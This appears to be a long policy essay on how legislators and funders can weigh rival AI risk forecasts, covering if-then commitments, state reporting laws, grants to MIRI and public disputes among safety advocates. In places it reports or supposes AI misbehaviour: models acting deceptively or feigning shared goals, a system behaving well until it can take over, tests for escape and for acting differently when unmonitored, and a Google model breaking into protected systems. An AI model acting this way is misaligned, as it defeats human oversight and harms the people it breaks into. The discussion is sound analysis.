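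In February 2026 Anthropic stopped implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Its main reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

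A legislator should therefore give a company's if-then commitment some weight as a guide to what the company will work on, but little as a prediction that it will stop. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would eventually have to replace them.

### Can the evidence come too late?

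*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. According to the post, AI has now done or nearly done everything on the list, and nobody has paused. The list was written with hindsight, so it can't show what people would really have agreed to. But Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that AI passed professional exams and difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and so they advise against triggers that set off an automatic response. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance and then disagree about what it means once AI has crossed it.

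A more basic objection is that action may come too late even if everyone keeps their promises. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that countries agree to act if AI reaches dangerous capabilities. One reader asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

Supporters reply that the trigger can be set well before the danger. How far before depends on how long the protections take to build and how fast AI is improving:

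trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 160 hours, and developers need a year to prepare. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, the trigger for starting preparations should be 160 / 2², or 40 hours. If it doubles every three months, the trigger should be 160 / 2⁴, or 10 hours. People who disagree about the pace of progress will therefore disagree about the trigger. But to set it, they only need to forecast the next year of progress, which they can soon check, rather than the date of superintelligence.

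This reply works if the danger grows gradually and people know roughly where it starts. It is much weaker against MIRI's argument that a system might behave well until it can take over, because tests before that point could give reassuring results. Anyone who gives that argument substantial weight has reason to want some restrictions before any trigger is met.

Uncertainty about where the danger starts also makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. If AI companies behave similarly, a clear trigger that they all accept may work better than a more accurate one that they keep disputing.

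Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to various emergencies, without having to agree on how likely each one is. The registry could reveal, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to act first. Companies might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, the bond would have to be enormous to outweigh the cost of a long pause.

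### Laws that produce information

Governments face what AI policy writers call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help. More than 100 experts contributed to it and had full control over its content. Its advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries).

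The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates risks by the kind of evidence behind them, rather than trying to settle the disagreement with a single risk estimate or a vote. It describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses as robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities depends more on models, laboratory studies and theory. It also lists gaps for researchers to fill. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This makes the report easier for people with opposing politics to accept, but legislators still have to decide how much theoretical evidence is enough.

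The report is also slow. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it omits the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. Sarma and colleagues think that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transformed the world in the late 2020s.

Researchers who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree about what they need to know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, recommends that policymakers make leading developers report more evidence. Three American states have passed laws that require some of this reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the rules in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

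| Law | Takes effect | Information it produces |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 |

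Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. None of these duties depends on whether MIRI or Gary Marcus is right. They cost far less than a long pause, and each could produce evidence that changes a more expensive decision later. If Marcus expects the reports to show that companies exaggerate and MIRI expects the opposite, both should welcome them.

Companies don't always volunteer this evidence. In May 2026 a Google model broke into protected systems at three companies during a test. AI Forecast Ledger records that Google had known since July but disclosed it only in September, after a newspaper asked. A 72-hour deadline would help in such a case if the law counted the break-in as a critical incident.

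The laws have weaknesses. A company can write a vague framework and then follow it. New York's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Independent audits should help because the auditor can compare a company's claims with its records, but the auditor's access and independence matter as much as they do for METR. The Illinois audits may come too late if the AI Futures Project is right about timelines.

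### How a funder can support several views

A foundation has more freedom than a legislature because it can fund people who contradict each other. Open Philanthropy calls its approach "worldview diversification." It puts substantial money behind each of several broad sets of beliefs it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one it thinks most likely to be right.

The main argument for splitting a budget among rival views is that the first grants in a neglected area usually do more good than later ones. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on the correct view does the same amount of good, whichever view that is. A foundation then does the most expected good by dividing its budget in proportion to its confidence in each view. With $100 million and confidence of 60, 30 and 10 percent, it should spend $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. If the last dollar did as much good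 as the first, it should spend all $100 million on the view it considers most likely.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund diversifies by using several recommenders. Each rates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and a computer program uses those ratings to distribute that recommender's share of the budget. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. Suppose three recommenders score project A 10, 0 and 0, and project B 4, 4 and 4. Averaging the scores would favour B, by 4 to 3.3, but the first recommender can still fund A.

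This protects unusual ideas from being averaged away. It suits projects whose worst result is wasted money, but it is riskier for projects that could do harm, such as safety research that also makes AI more capable. For those, a funder should give the other recommenders' objections more weight.

A funder can also focus on the situations where its money would achieve the most, even if they aren't the most likely. The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy's grants gave this as a reason to plan for dangerous AI that arrives early. The example below uses invented figures to show the same reasoning for a single grant.

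| View | Chance that it is right | Reduction in risk if it is right (percentage points) | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | 60% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| The danger is real, but precautions help a lot | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Almost any attempt to build superintelligence ends in disaster | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Nearly four-fifths of the expected benefit comes from the second view, although the funder thinks it is probably wrong. Such a funder might still spend most of its money on that view, so outsiders can't work out its risk estimate from its grants. The reasoning is also easy to abuse, because the funder has to guess the figures in the third column and can choose ones that favour work it already likes.

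### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI, a group with much more pessimistic views than its own. It explained in an unusually frank grant report that it made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

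The foundation had examined five results that MIRI chose as some of its best recent work. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The foundation concluded that the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years, and that criticism looks stronger now.

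The reviews were weaker evidence than the effort behind them suggests. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, their reaction had a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the prediction also protected MIRI from an unfavourable result. The foundation admitted that it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the work, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

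The funder supported MIRI partly because of this uncertainty. If the funder's assessment was wrong, the research could be very valuable, and few others would fund it. The funder also thought the field would benefit from people who assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophe and looked for ways that standard approaches could fail. Other reasons were MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values and the time its staff had spent on the review.

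Reputation affected the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The commenter who remembered the lower figure as $500,000 had the range wrong, but was right that the amount was meant as a signal. The report also says that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It doesn't say that the foundation feared for its own credibility with academics, which was the rumour the commenter repeated. The main reason it gives for rejecting the larger grant is doubt about the research.

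A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of one MIRI result. The foundation had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like too strong an endorsement.

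One enthusiastic review can be misleading if a funder has asked many people. If each of ten reviewers had a 5 percent chance of loving weak work, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent. The foundation took some account of this doubt. It remained sceptical of the research overall and said that the review alone would not normally have justified such a grant. But it had become more confident that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

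Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2.65 million, an amount set by combining a committee's judgements, and a further $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants, all made before ChatGPT's release, came to about $14.6 million. They show that Open Philanthropy gave substantial money to people far more worried about AI than it was, but not that MIRI's views influenced its other grants.

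### Paying for a better record

A funder can also pay to make future claims easier to judge. The cheapest way is probably a public register of predictions. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* proposes one that would collect forecasts from interviews, posts and podcasts, including forecasts by influential people who never joined a forecasting site. If the register's staff recorded every prediction that met a fixed rule, critics could no longer choose only the most embarrassing examples.

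The register should ask for probabilities as well. The State of AI Report, an annual review published by an investor, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, marking 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That is 48 percent correct, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly correct ones. This is a good example of openness, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the forecasters are skilled. Getting 48 percent right would be excellent if everyone else had given the events a 10 percent chance, but poor if everyone else had thought them nearly certain.

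Funders could also pay for better measurements of intermediate milestones. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and reconsidering any plan that assumes long timelines if that share passes 50 percent. They also want independent organizations to run tests that AI companies can't see in advance. AI Forecast Ledger reports that Anthropic has proposed publishing measures of how much AI builds its own successors, how well people oversee its agents, and what resources go into new models. If several companies published such figures in the same form, outsiders could compare them without relying on one company's account.

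Major model releases offer a chance to test rival views several times a year. Before each release, a funder could pay MIRI, the developer, a sceptic and some superforecasters to give probabilities for the results of specific tests. One test could check whether the model tries to escape from a secure environment, and another whether it behaves differently when nobody seems to be monitoring it. An independent evaluator would then run the tests and publish the forecasters' scores.

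Such a record could become useful fairly quickly. Suppose one organization gives each bad result a 30 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. If the first is right, the results would favour it by 20 to 1 after about 20 independent questions, on average. If the second is right, reaching the same odds in its favour would take about 26. Questions about a single model would not be independent, so this might take several years of releases, but that is still much faster than waiting for quiet years to settle the matter.

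The funder would have to choose the questions carefully, since even the best cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration seemed likely to change people's risk estimates very little. Before paying for a test, the funder should ask each side how much each possible result would change its estimate. If neither side's estimate would change, the test won't help anyone decide whom to believe, though it may still help make models safer.

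Funders have already paid for some future evidence, since the next XPT questions resolve in 2030. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists several that go beyond benchmarks, including how many people in wealthy countries are working, how much of the American economy consists of software and information services, and whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties. Forecasters' accuracy over shorter periods was not related to their views of long-run risk, and the 2030 results will show whether the same is true over five to eight years.

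The questions about disease and nuclear war may be more informative than they seem, because they partly test a general belief that the world is fragile, which may underlie some high estimates of AI risk. They can't test whether superintelligence would seize power, and many of the decisions they could inform will come before 2030. A funder who wants better evidence sooner could ask the original participants now for new forecasts on questions that resolve in 2027 and 2028.

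## What do public disputes over who was right cost?

Until someone keeps a fair register of predictions, people will keep arguing on blogs and social media about who was right. The clearest harm is that they misstate what their rivals believe. They also lose time and goodwill, and may slightly weaken public support for action. But open argument has also corrected mistakes that years of private conversation had not corrected.

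### The exchange between Bensinger, Alexander and Shlegeris

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but posts in his own name, said in 2026 that effective altruists' overall effect on AI risk was only about 55 percent likely to be positive. When someone asked what they had done wrong, he answered on X that they had helped to fund and staff two of the leading AI companies, and that they managed how they sounded instead of saying what they thought. He said that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy, expected vastly superhuman AI soon but refused to discuss dangers that nobody could yet observe, and played down their fears to look respectable and gain influence.

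He also accused them of a double standard. He said they assumed, until proven wrong, that researchers could make superintelligence safe and that governments could not agree to stop it, whereas engineers normally have to show that a design is safe.

Bensinger's best evidence came in a later clarification. Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, yet Bensinger quotes him telling lawmakers that long-term risks are "abstract and distant" and that it may be best to approach them through more imminent ones. Amodei has also given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", but only when an interviewer asked, and Bensinger doubts that outsiders know what the phrase means. Bensinger would judge a company by what the public learns from its average statement, giving the most visible statements the most weight, so a few frightening paragraphs in a long essay wouldn't make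 up for years of cheerful announcements.

Alexander replied that the accusation was untrue. Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Neither he nor Amodei thinks the situation is hopeless, so they don't call it that. Alexander's larger complaint was that MIRI and a few campaigners were sabotaging other plans to force everyone into their own. He thinks every plan for surviving AI will probably fail, so people should try many at once, including campaigning for a pause and working inside the companies. If MIRI and these campaigners had got their way years ago, he argued, the race would now be among firms that hardly cared about the danger. The world might have gained a couple of years, but people would have woken up to the danger that much later.

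Buck Shlegeris, the founder of Redwood Research, disagreed with both Bensinger and Alexander in a long response. He said Bensinger had grouped together people who believe different things. He thinks Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 percent, which Shlegeris considers indefensible. The people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy generally put it higher, he said, and had studied it in detail for years. He added that they had never pressed him to play down his own concerns. He also rejected Alexander's claim of sabotage, writing that MIRI uses very little of its support to attack other safety advocates and that its staff say false things about effective altruists mainly because they are angry with them.

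Both men then conceded some points. Bensinger apologized for a "needlessly confusing and sloppy" description that confused the current views of a few leaders with the general habits of a movement. He also regretted mixing sarcastic criticism into his summary of their views. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others. He had assumed that if enough of MIRI's communications staff said something in a serious voice, it was MIRI's position.

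Bensinger's grouping had some basis. A commenter pointed out that many of the movement's safety researchers now work at Anthropic, as does Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, who is married to one of the company's founders. But groups with close ties can hold different beliefs, and a funder who relied on the original post would have misjudged several people's risk estimates.

### How far a summary can miss

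An earlier case shows how large such an error can be. MacAskill had posted a short, critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger replied as if MacAskill were broadly content with how AI companies were behaving. This shocked Shlegeris, who had discussed the subject with MacAskill. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 percent and thought the companies reckless.

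Bensinger explained that he had taken "enormously important" as something a polite person might say about a risk of 1 in 10,000. The gap between that and 5 percent is:

0.05 / 0.0001 = 500

He admitted he had been overconfident, but thought MacAskill had been cagey and that most readers would interpret the review as he had. He also objected that people seemed much less interested in MacAskill's misstatements of MIRI's position. In the same discussion, he corrected a claim that the book would ban anyone from owning more than eight graphics chips. The book suggests eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, which cost around $30,000 each, as a possible threshold for international monitoring.

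MacAskill's review had more than 100,000 views on X. A correction several replies down in a forum discussion reaches far fewer people, so readers can go on believing this kind of error after it has been retracted.

### Time, goodwill and allies

Part of the 2026 discussion became an argument over whether Cotra had once urged people to play down their concerns. One commenter remembered her saying something of the kind, and another did not. The second asked ChatGPT to search her writings and reported that it had found nothing, but the first pointed to a passage in the same answer that described "clear resonances" with the accusation. The first commenter said that finding real quotations would take a long time and that there was only about a 75 percent chance the remarks existed in writing. The two had spent a good deal of effort on a question neither could settle, about views that the first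 commenter agreed Cotra no longer expressed.

The disputes also visibly reduced goodwill, though this loss is harder to measure. Alexander supported MIRI's campaign for a pause in theory but hesitated to help because he feared MIRI would use any support for "knifing other safety advocates". Shlegeris wrote that he wished Bensinger would stop working on AI safety. Shlegeris also favours pausing AI, so all three wanted much the same policy. Their apologies may have repaired some of the damage.

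Alexander believes that MIRI also drives away possible allies. He often hears from people who were put off by MIRI and took AI risk seriously only after reading him. These people are a biased sample, because anyone MIRI persuaded has no reason to write and thank Alexander. Shlegeris thought Amodei's main difficulty was that catastrophe sounds implausible to most people, and that his core audience had never heard of MIRI. Field's survey gives this some support, since MIRI can hardly have put off experts who barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Even so, 78 percent of those surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

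Specialists have made both complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes their field had made. Some said it had put people off with weird or extreme views, and others said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Many participants criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

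None of this shows that quarrels themselves drive people away, since an extreme claim can do that without one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. To help find out whether quarrels have an effect of their own, someone could run the same survey at two events, one where MIRI and a rival debate the danger and another where they argue about each other's record.

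### What disagreement does to public trust

Most people will see only that experts are arguing. Research on other sciences gives some idea of how they might react, provided we distinguish disagreement from stated uncertainty. A scientist who puts a risk between 5 and 15 percent is stating uncertainty, while two scientists who put it at 1 and 90 percent disagree, even if each sounds completely sure.

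In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) describe a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how much scientists seemed to agree about an environmental problem. Hearing of even a small sceptical minority reduced support for acting on the problem. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that people assume scientists agree unless they hear otherwise.

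*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) describes a more complicated result from the same researchers, who used levels of agreement such as 60, 80 and 98 percent. More agreement increased support only among people who already trusted scientists, and reduced it among people with little trust, possibly because it looked like collusion. An AI safety movement that hid its disputes might therefore reassure people who already trust it while making those who distrust it more suspicious.

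The review covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Disagreement among scientists never had a positive overall effect on belief, credibility or willingness to act, and it accounted for most of the negative effects. Uncertainty expressed in numbers, as a range or a probability, never had a negative overall effect. Many of the experiments were small, and the effect varied by subject. Gustafson and Rice tested 2,247 people themselves in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), and found that disagreement did some harm to messages about climate change but none to messages about food labels or dangerous machinery.

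In a later review, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) averaged results from 43 articles and found that disagreement and numerical uncertainty both made attitudes slightly less favourable, but neither affected credibility. The earlier review's more reassuring finding about numbers can also be right, because a small harm may be too weak to detect in most single experiments and still appear in the average.

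*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared expressing uncertainty in numbers with expressing it in words. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, some participants read only a figure, such as a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Others read the figure with either a range (17,000 to 215,000) or a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

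The table gives average effects in standard deviations. The last column shows the percentile where someone otherwise at the 50th would end up.

| What people read | What changed | Effect | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among scientists (Guo and colleagues) | Attitudes | −0.12 | 45th |
| Uncertainty in numbers (Guo and colleagues) | Attitudes | −0.15 | 44th |
| A numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | Trust in the figure | −0.15 | 44th |
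| A numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | Trust in the source | −0.03 | 49th |
| Uncertainty in words (van der Bles and colleagues) | Trust in the figure | −0.55 | 29th |
| Uncertainty in words (van der Bles and colleagues) | Trust in the source | −0.21 | 42nd |

The researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Readers who saw unemployment given as 3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure less certain but did not lose trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but not in its source.

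An organization that gives an honest numerical range therefore has little reason to worry about its public reputation, and would probably do worse with a vague warning. But these studies used ranges for present facts, such as unemployment. People may react differently to a range for the risk of human extinction, especially one as wide as 1 to 40 percent.

Readers' trust also depends on who is disagreeing. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, gave people short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. In the first of their three experiments, with 105 students, trust in the original scientist was 0.39 standard deviations higher when the critic came from the wrong field, but only 0.15 higher when the critic had a vested interest. Participants in the other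 two experiments hardly reacted to vested interests. If people treat AI disputes similarly, a critic's investments will influence the audience less than they should. Every article included a critic, so the experiment can't show how much the disagreement itself reduced trust.

Announcing that experts agree may not restore support. In an experiment with 1,104 people, Van der Linden, Leizerowitz and colleagues found that raising people's estimate of scientific agreement also raised their belief in climate change (*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*). *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who thought more experts agreed about vaccination were more supportive of it, but did not find that this belief caused their support.

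A public quarrel about credit would mislead people if they mistook it for a disagreement about danger. Someone who saw only the insults between Alexander and Bensinger could easily miss that both are very worried about AI. Experts on AI risk do also disagree about the danger, and a voter who becomes less certain on learning this has reacted sensibly. Climate change is different because about 97 percent of specialists agree that humans are causing it, so a news report that gives equal time to a dissenter misleads its audience.

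### Why forecasters stay vague

People who make explicit forecasts have more to fear from rivals than from the public. An OpenAI employee once admitted hesitating to state a belief openly because another AI safety organization might print the quote on the side of a truck. The employee wasn't sure this was justified but expected to keep hesitating. Cotra noted in her long draft on timelines that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked people not to share it widely in a form that would lose the detail. In the December 2025 dispute, Yudkowsky used the draft's median against Open Philanthropy, while his critics had only hints of his own forecasts to use against him.

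Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions and gives each an 80 percent chance. The chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent predictions and correctly gives each an 80 percent chance of coming true. There is about an 89 percent chance that at least one will fail, giving critics who quote only failures something to quote. That chance falls to 20 percent if the forecaster makes one prediction, and close to zero if they only hint at what they expect. Forecasters who care about their reputation will therefore learn to hint, even if their stated probabilities are accurate.

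A better rule would score every forecast and give silence a score too. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the calibrated forecaster can expect an average of:

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

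If the scorer treats silence as a forecast of 50 percent, anyone who stayed silent gets 0.25, and the person who made the forecasts does better. The rule is also consistent with Yudkowsky's point that "I don't know" is better than a wrong number, because someone who says 80 percent about events that happen only half the time scores 0.34 on average, worse than silence. For unlikely events, the scorer should replace 50 percent with the median of other people's forecasts. Otherwise, anyone could do better than those who stayed silent by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

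### What open argument corrects

Bensinger wrote so harshly partly because people had raised the same concerns more gently for years without prompting a serious reckoning. He recalls that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people replied that it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk because the head of DeepMind, a rival company, was untrustworthy. Bensinger now calls Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster. Whether or not he is right, a public argument about that grant gives future funders and other outsiders something they can examine and learn from, which a private warning does not.

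Criticism may also deter spin. A chief executive who expects someone to compare his interviews with his testimony has a reason to make them match. Bensinger cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who objected that an essay by Amodei implied Anthropic had the technical risks under control. Greenblatt disagreed, and expected that many of the company's safety staff did too.

People sometimes learn from being wrong in public. In one discussion after ChatGPT's release, a participant wrote that people who thought doom likely had been far too pessimistic about governments, which had begun to respond. Another admitted having shared this pessimism and resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works unless he backed them with a clear model. Nobody lost a friendship over this change, perhaps because the first participant had begun by listing mistakes on several sides, including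 his own.

### Should early warnings earn trust?

The journalist Dylan Matthews was alarmed by how many people were talking about AI at an effective altruism conference in 2015. He worried in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he called this an obvious mistake. He had reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing. He now thinks those institutions are much worse at prediction than he had supposed, and trusts the people who worried early "much, much more".

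Matthews now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, so he has some interest in the community's reputation, though admitting a published error isn't comfortable. His strongest evidence is that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted 2025's AI progress very accurately at the end of 2024, although they underestimated revenue. His evidence from 2015 is weaker because he picked out people who later became prominent, including a co-founder of Anthropic and Shlegeris himself. He mentions that the Extropians, another group fond of bold predictions, had a poor record on some of them. A fair test of the people who worried early about AI would include everyone at the conference and the groups that nobody celebrates now.

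Matthews also limits his claim about what they were right about. They agreed that AI might improve quickly and transform society, but disagreed about how dangerous it was, and still do. One long-time sceptic who read his article accepted that they had been right about progress but saw no clear evidence that they had made AI safer. The sceptic argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Defenders pointed to government safety institutes and independent evaluators, which the movement had helped to staff. Another reader replied that these are ways of pursuing safety, and that the sceptic had asked for evidence that AI had become safer.

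The blogger henryaj makes a harsher objection in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, arguing that some of the people who foresaw the danger helped create it. Christiano and Amodei helped invent a training method that uses human ratings to turn a language model into a useful assistant. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also made AI a much better product. People from the same movement worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for one language model while many colleagues doubted the idea would work.

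henryaj compares this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept the idea secret and urged colleagues not to publish. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only once he believed that Germany was building one. The early AI worriers, on this account, skipped the first stage and started a race that might not have begun so soon. henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened without them.

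Alexander made a similar charge against MIRI, saying that it introduced DeepMind's founders to investors and helped interest Altman and Musk in AI. Bensinger calls the story that MIRI set off the AI boom a myth, and says that in his 13 years there, fear of speeding up AI has constrained everything he has written. Shlegeris thought Alexander's charge quite unfair. Settling the dispute would require knowing whether DeepMind would have found other investors and how soon Altman and Musk would have become interested anyway.

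Even if the objection is right, it doesn't make the early forecasts less accurate. A legislator could still trust these forecasters more than others about what AI will be able to do next. But several of them now ask for trust in a plan, such as building the technology first so that it is built safely. The objection does count against them there, because they may have misjudged the effects of their own work even though they foresaw the danger.

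### Arguing with fewer errors

Quoting a rival's own words would have prevented much of the trouble in 2026. Bensinger wrote his summary to make the flaws in the views obvious, and hoped readers would realize this. A commenter argued that a writer may publish a summary its target wouldn't accept but should say so, though many readers will miss even a clear label.

Quotations can mislead too. Alexander's quotations from Karnofsky and Amodei were real, but Bensinger answered that such remarks are rare and hard to find. Each side could keep producing real quotations without settling the dispute. They would do better to agree on a sample before looking, such as every statement Anthropic made to legislators in one year.

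A critic can also check with the rival before publishing. After the MacAskill episode, Bensinger concluded that he should have laid out two opposite views MacAskill might hold and the different bad consequence of each. MacAskill could then have said which he accepted. Shlegeris suggested having an AI model compare a summary with the original, and reported that Claude had found Bensinger's summary unfair. This is an easy way to catch gross errors, but two people can read the same model's answer differently, as happened in the argument over Cotra's writings.

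For claims about the future, the parties can write down dates and probabilities and have someone else score them. Whether Anthropic plays down its fears is a question about the present, and judges could answer it, one chosen by each side. They would read the agreed sample and write down the chance of catastrophe that an ordinary reader would infer from it. An outside body would ask the company's leaders and safety staff for their own estimates in confidence, using the same definition of catastrophe. If readers would infer 2 percent and the leaders believed 15, Bensinger would be right about the leaders. If the numbers were close, he would owe Amodei a retraction. The definition matters because Shlegeris's figure of under 5 percent and Amodei's 25 percent may describe different events. Alexander thinks Amodei is also worried about a permanent dictatorship, which could happen without misaligned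 AI.

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had months to resolve a much larger disagreement, and their views barely changed. This question is narrower, and a few weeks of reading should be enough to answer it. The company would have to let its staff reply honestly, and the outside body would have to publish only the medians, so that nobody had to fear having their own number publicized.
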